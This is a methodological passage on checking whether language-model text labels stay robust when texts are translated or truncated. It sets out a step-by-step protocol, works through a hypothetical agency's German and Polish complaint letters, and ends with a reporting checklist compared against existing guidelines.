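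That last result is surprising because in large samples a correction with the best λ cannot be less precise than human labels alone. Small samples may explain part of it. Yue and Vance found that nominal 95% intervals from one such correction contained the true value in as few as 55% of simulated audits when the result depended heavily on a few comments that a random sample rarely includes. Their method selects those comments more often and weights them to compensate. With 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its intervals were on average three quarters as wide as those of a standard correction.

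Analysts who want to stop labelling as soon as the estimate is precise enough need more labels than those who fix the sample size in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses three current models to help estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, with intervals that stay valid however often the analyst looks at them. Its method needed 616 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, and the best competing method needed 742. A fixed sample of about 380 human labels would give the same width without any model.

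Two common rules for the number of human labels are too crude. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts label 5–10% of the collection, but precision depends on the number of labels rather than the percentage. Five percent of 2,000 texts is 100 labels, while five percent of a million is 50,000. Törnberg gives a practical minimum of 20 to 30 texts per category. If the model labels 80% of 25 texts correctly, the 95% interval is about 16 points either way, so a sample of that size can reveal little except very poor performance.

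### A protocol

1. **State the claim that must survive.** "The labels are robust" is too vague to test. "Complaints about safety are more common in country A than in country B" is not.
2. **Choose the shifts that real use will bring.** If the pipeline translates with one particular program and cuts at one particular limit, the check should do the same.
3. **Draw the sample.** Start with a random sample, then add extra texts with rare labels and extra texts over the length limit. Record each text's chance of selection, because the analysis has to weight the extra texts down.
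4. **Fix the margins and the instructions in advance.** Someone who sees the results first can always find a margin that they meet.
5. **Run the original form twice.** This gives the repeat-run baseline. Subtracting the noise properly also takes a second run of each shifted form.
6. **Run the shifted versions, one factor at a time and then combined.** The single shifts show the cause of a change, and the combination shows what will happen in use.
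7. **Have people relabel a sample of changed and unchanged texts in both forms.** They should not see the model's labels or know which ones changed. The unchanged texts are there to reveal errors that the model makes every time.
8. **Recompute the study's result under each version.**

Step 3 includes extra rare labels because these are often less stable. *Old Experience Helps* (Li, 2025) had three Llama models sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, of which 79% were new findings and 7.5% interesting hypotheses. It then reordered the options and reversed the question, asking which contribution was not the paper's main one. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and about half of the correct labels in the rare categories were unreliable. The reversed question is also harder, so some of those changes may reflect the models' trouble with the word "not".

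### The protocol applied to one study

A hypothetical consumer agency has 24,000 letters of complaint about household appliances, half in German and half in Polish. It wants to know whether safety complaints are more common in the Polish letters. In a first run on the untranslated letters, the language model labels 18% of the Polish letters and 12% of the German ones "safety", a gap of 6 percentage points. For regular use, the agency plans to translate every letter into English and cut it at a fixed length. The model's instructions are in English in both cases.

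The agency decides that the gap may move by at most 3 points, half its size. In a pilot, translation changed 8% of the Polish labels and 6% of the German ones. If the true change in the gap is zero, the number of letters needed per language for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.08 + 0.06) / 0.03² ≈ 1,333.

The agency draws 1,400 random letters per language. Only 5% of letters exceed the length limit, so the agency adds 300 long letters per language and analyses them separately. The next table shows the results for the random letters.

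| Version | German "safety" | Polish "safety" | Gap, points | Labels changed (German / Polish) | Change in gap, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first run | 12.0% | 18.0% | 6.0 | – | – |
| Original, second run | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 | 2.0% / 2.0% | −1.0 to +0.7 |
| Cut | 12.0% | 17.5% | 5.5 | 2.1% / 2.9% | −1.5 to +0.5 |
| Translated | 11.5% | 13.0% | 1.5 | 5.5% / 9.0% | −6.2 to −2.8 |
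| Translated and cut | 11.5% | 12.5% | 1.0 | 6.1% / 9.8% | −6.7 to −3.3 |

Truncation passes the test, but it changed 60 of 300 labels in the extra sample of long Polish letters. The agency should therefore raise the limit or split those letters before drawing any conclusions about them.

Translation fails the check. It changed the labels of 126 Polish letters, 98 from "safety" to another label and 28 from another label to "safety". The translator may be losing warnings about danger. To check this, the agency has Polish readers label all 126 letters, along with some whose label did not change.

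| Model's label, original → translation | Letters | Relabelled | "Safety" according to readers | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety → other | 98 | 98 | 21 | 21 |
| other → safety | 28 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| safety → safety | 154 | 77 | 70 | 140 |
| other → other | 1,120 | 280 | 7 | 28 |
| All | 1,400 | 483 | 112 | 203 |

The counts in the last column are multiplied by 2 where readers saw half the letters and by 4 where they saw a quarter. The total is 203 safety letters, or 14.5%, so the model's 18% for the original letters was too high. Of the 98 letters that lost the label, 77 were not about safety. Many of them contain *awaria*, an everyday Polish word for a breakdown, which the model apparently took as a sign of danger.

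Other readers label the English translations without seeing the Polish. Their labels match those of the first readers for 91% of the letters, almost as often as two readers of the Polish originals agree with each other (92%). The translations therefore seem to preserve what the label depends on.

The same procedure gives 12.5% for the German letters, so the gap between the countries is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +5. The agency can no longer claim that the countries differ. The translated letters give a gap of 1.5 points, much closer to the human result than the 6 points from the originals. The translated version misses 49 of the 203 Polish safety letters, compared with 42 for the original version, but it has only 28 false alarms instead of 91. Treating the original labels as correct would have led the agency to choose the worse version.

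The agency could also have skipped the model and used only human labels. It would then need about 553 human labels per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points. According to Chen and colleagues' formula, using the model would reduce this to about 277 if R² is 0.5. A model that finds 77% of the safety letters and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give roughly that R². Whether the saving justifies the model and the check depends on what else the agency wants to do with 24,000 labels.

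### Interpreting the results

Each relabelled text falls into one of five groups.

| Model's label | People's labels | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Match it in both forms | Stable and correct | Use either version |
| Unchanged | Differ from it in at least one form | Stable but wrong | Revise the instructions or correct the estimate |
| Changed | Change in the same way | The shift altered what the text supports | Fix the translation or the cut |
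| Changed | Stay the same | The model is wrong in at least one form | Use the version that people agree with more often |
| Changed | People disagree with one another | The text or the codebook is ambiguous | Clarify the codebook and report a range |

Ambiguous texts may be common. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with human coders on texts from political science studies. In the half of the studies where the coders agreed more, the models matched a coder's label on about 89% of the texts on which the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% of those on which they disagreed. For one study, the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases to the codebook. Agreement between the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and most recent models improved too, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

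If some texts remain ambiguous, the researchers recommend reporting a range. The lower end counts all ambiguous texts as negative, and the upper end counts them all as positive. Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are labeled positive and 80 texts are ambiguous, including 40 of those labeled positive. The share of positive texts is then between 16% and 24%.

The researchers also conclude that label quality gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models. They found similar levels of agreement, but agreement does not rule out errors that favour one group of texts. In Yue and Vance's comparison, the Claude models distorted the slope most, even though they agreed with the human raters better than five open models did when each model flagged as many comments as the raters. A human-labelled sample is still necessary when the labels are used in a comparison.

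### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the check and apply a different margin. That takes the following information:

- the claim, the margin and when the analyst fixed them
- the model's exact version, the dates of the runs and all settings
- the full prompts in every language, and the code that turns answers into labels
- the translator, its version and any corrections by hand
- the length limit, which part of the text the software keeps, and the share of texts cut in each language
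- the number of runs and the repeat-run baseline
- the share of unusable answers in each version, and how the analyst counted them
- the full table of changes from each label to each other label
- results by language and by label, with confidence intervals
- who relabelled the texts, which languages they know and how often they agreed
- the study's main result under every version, including the inconvenient ones

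Keeping the model's probabilities, where they are available, also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the correction with human labels can be more precise when it uses these probabilities rather than only the model's final labels.

Existing guidelines cover only part of this list. The next table compares the list with Törnberg's advice, Baumann and colleagues' recommendations, and the checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, the review of multilingual model judges.

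| Item | Törnberg | Baumann and colleagues | *Challenges and Recommendations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompts and settings | yes | yes | no |
| Comparison with human labels | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate validation for each language | yes | no | yes |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | yes | no | no |
| The study's result under several versions | no | yes | no |
| Equivalence margin | no | no | no |
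| Translator | no | no | no |
| Cut rule and share of texts cut | no | no | no |
| Share of unusable answers | no | no | no |

Other guidelines have a wider scope. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science that appears in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), covers every use of language models in a study, from generating hypotheses to testing the models themselves. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates requirements from recommendations. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) includes methods for carrying label errors through to the final analysis, a step that most robustness checks leave out.

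The missing items take little work to add. A report can describe the translator, the rule for cutting texts and the margin in one sentence each, and a few lines of code can count the cut texts and the unusable answers.
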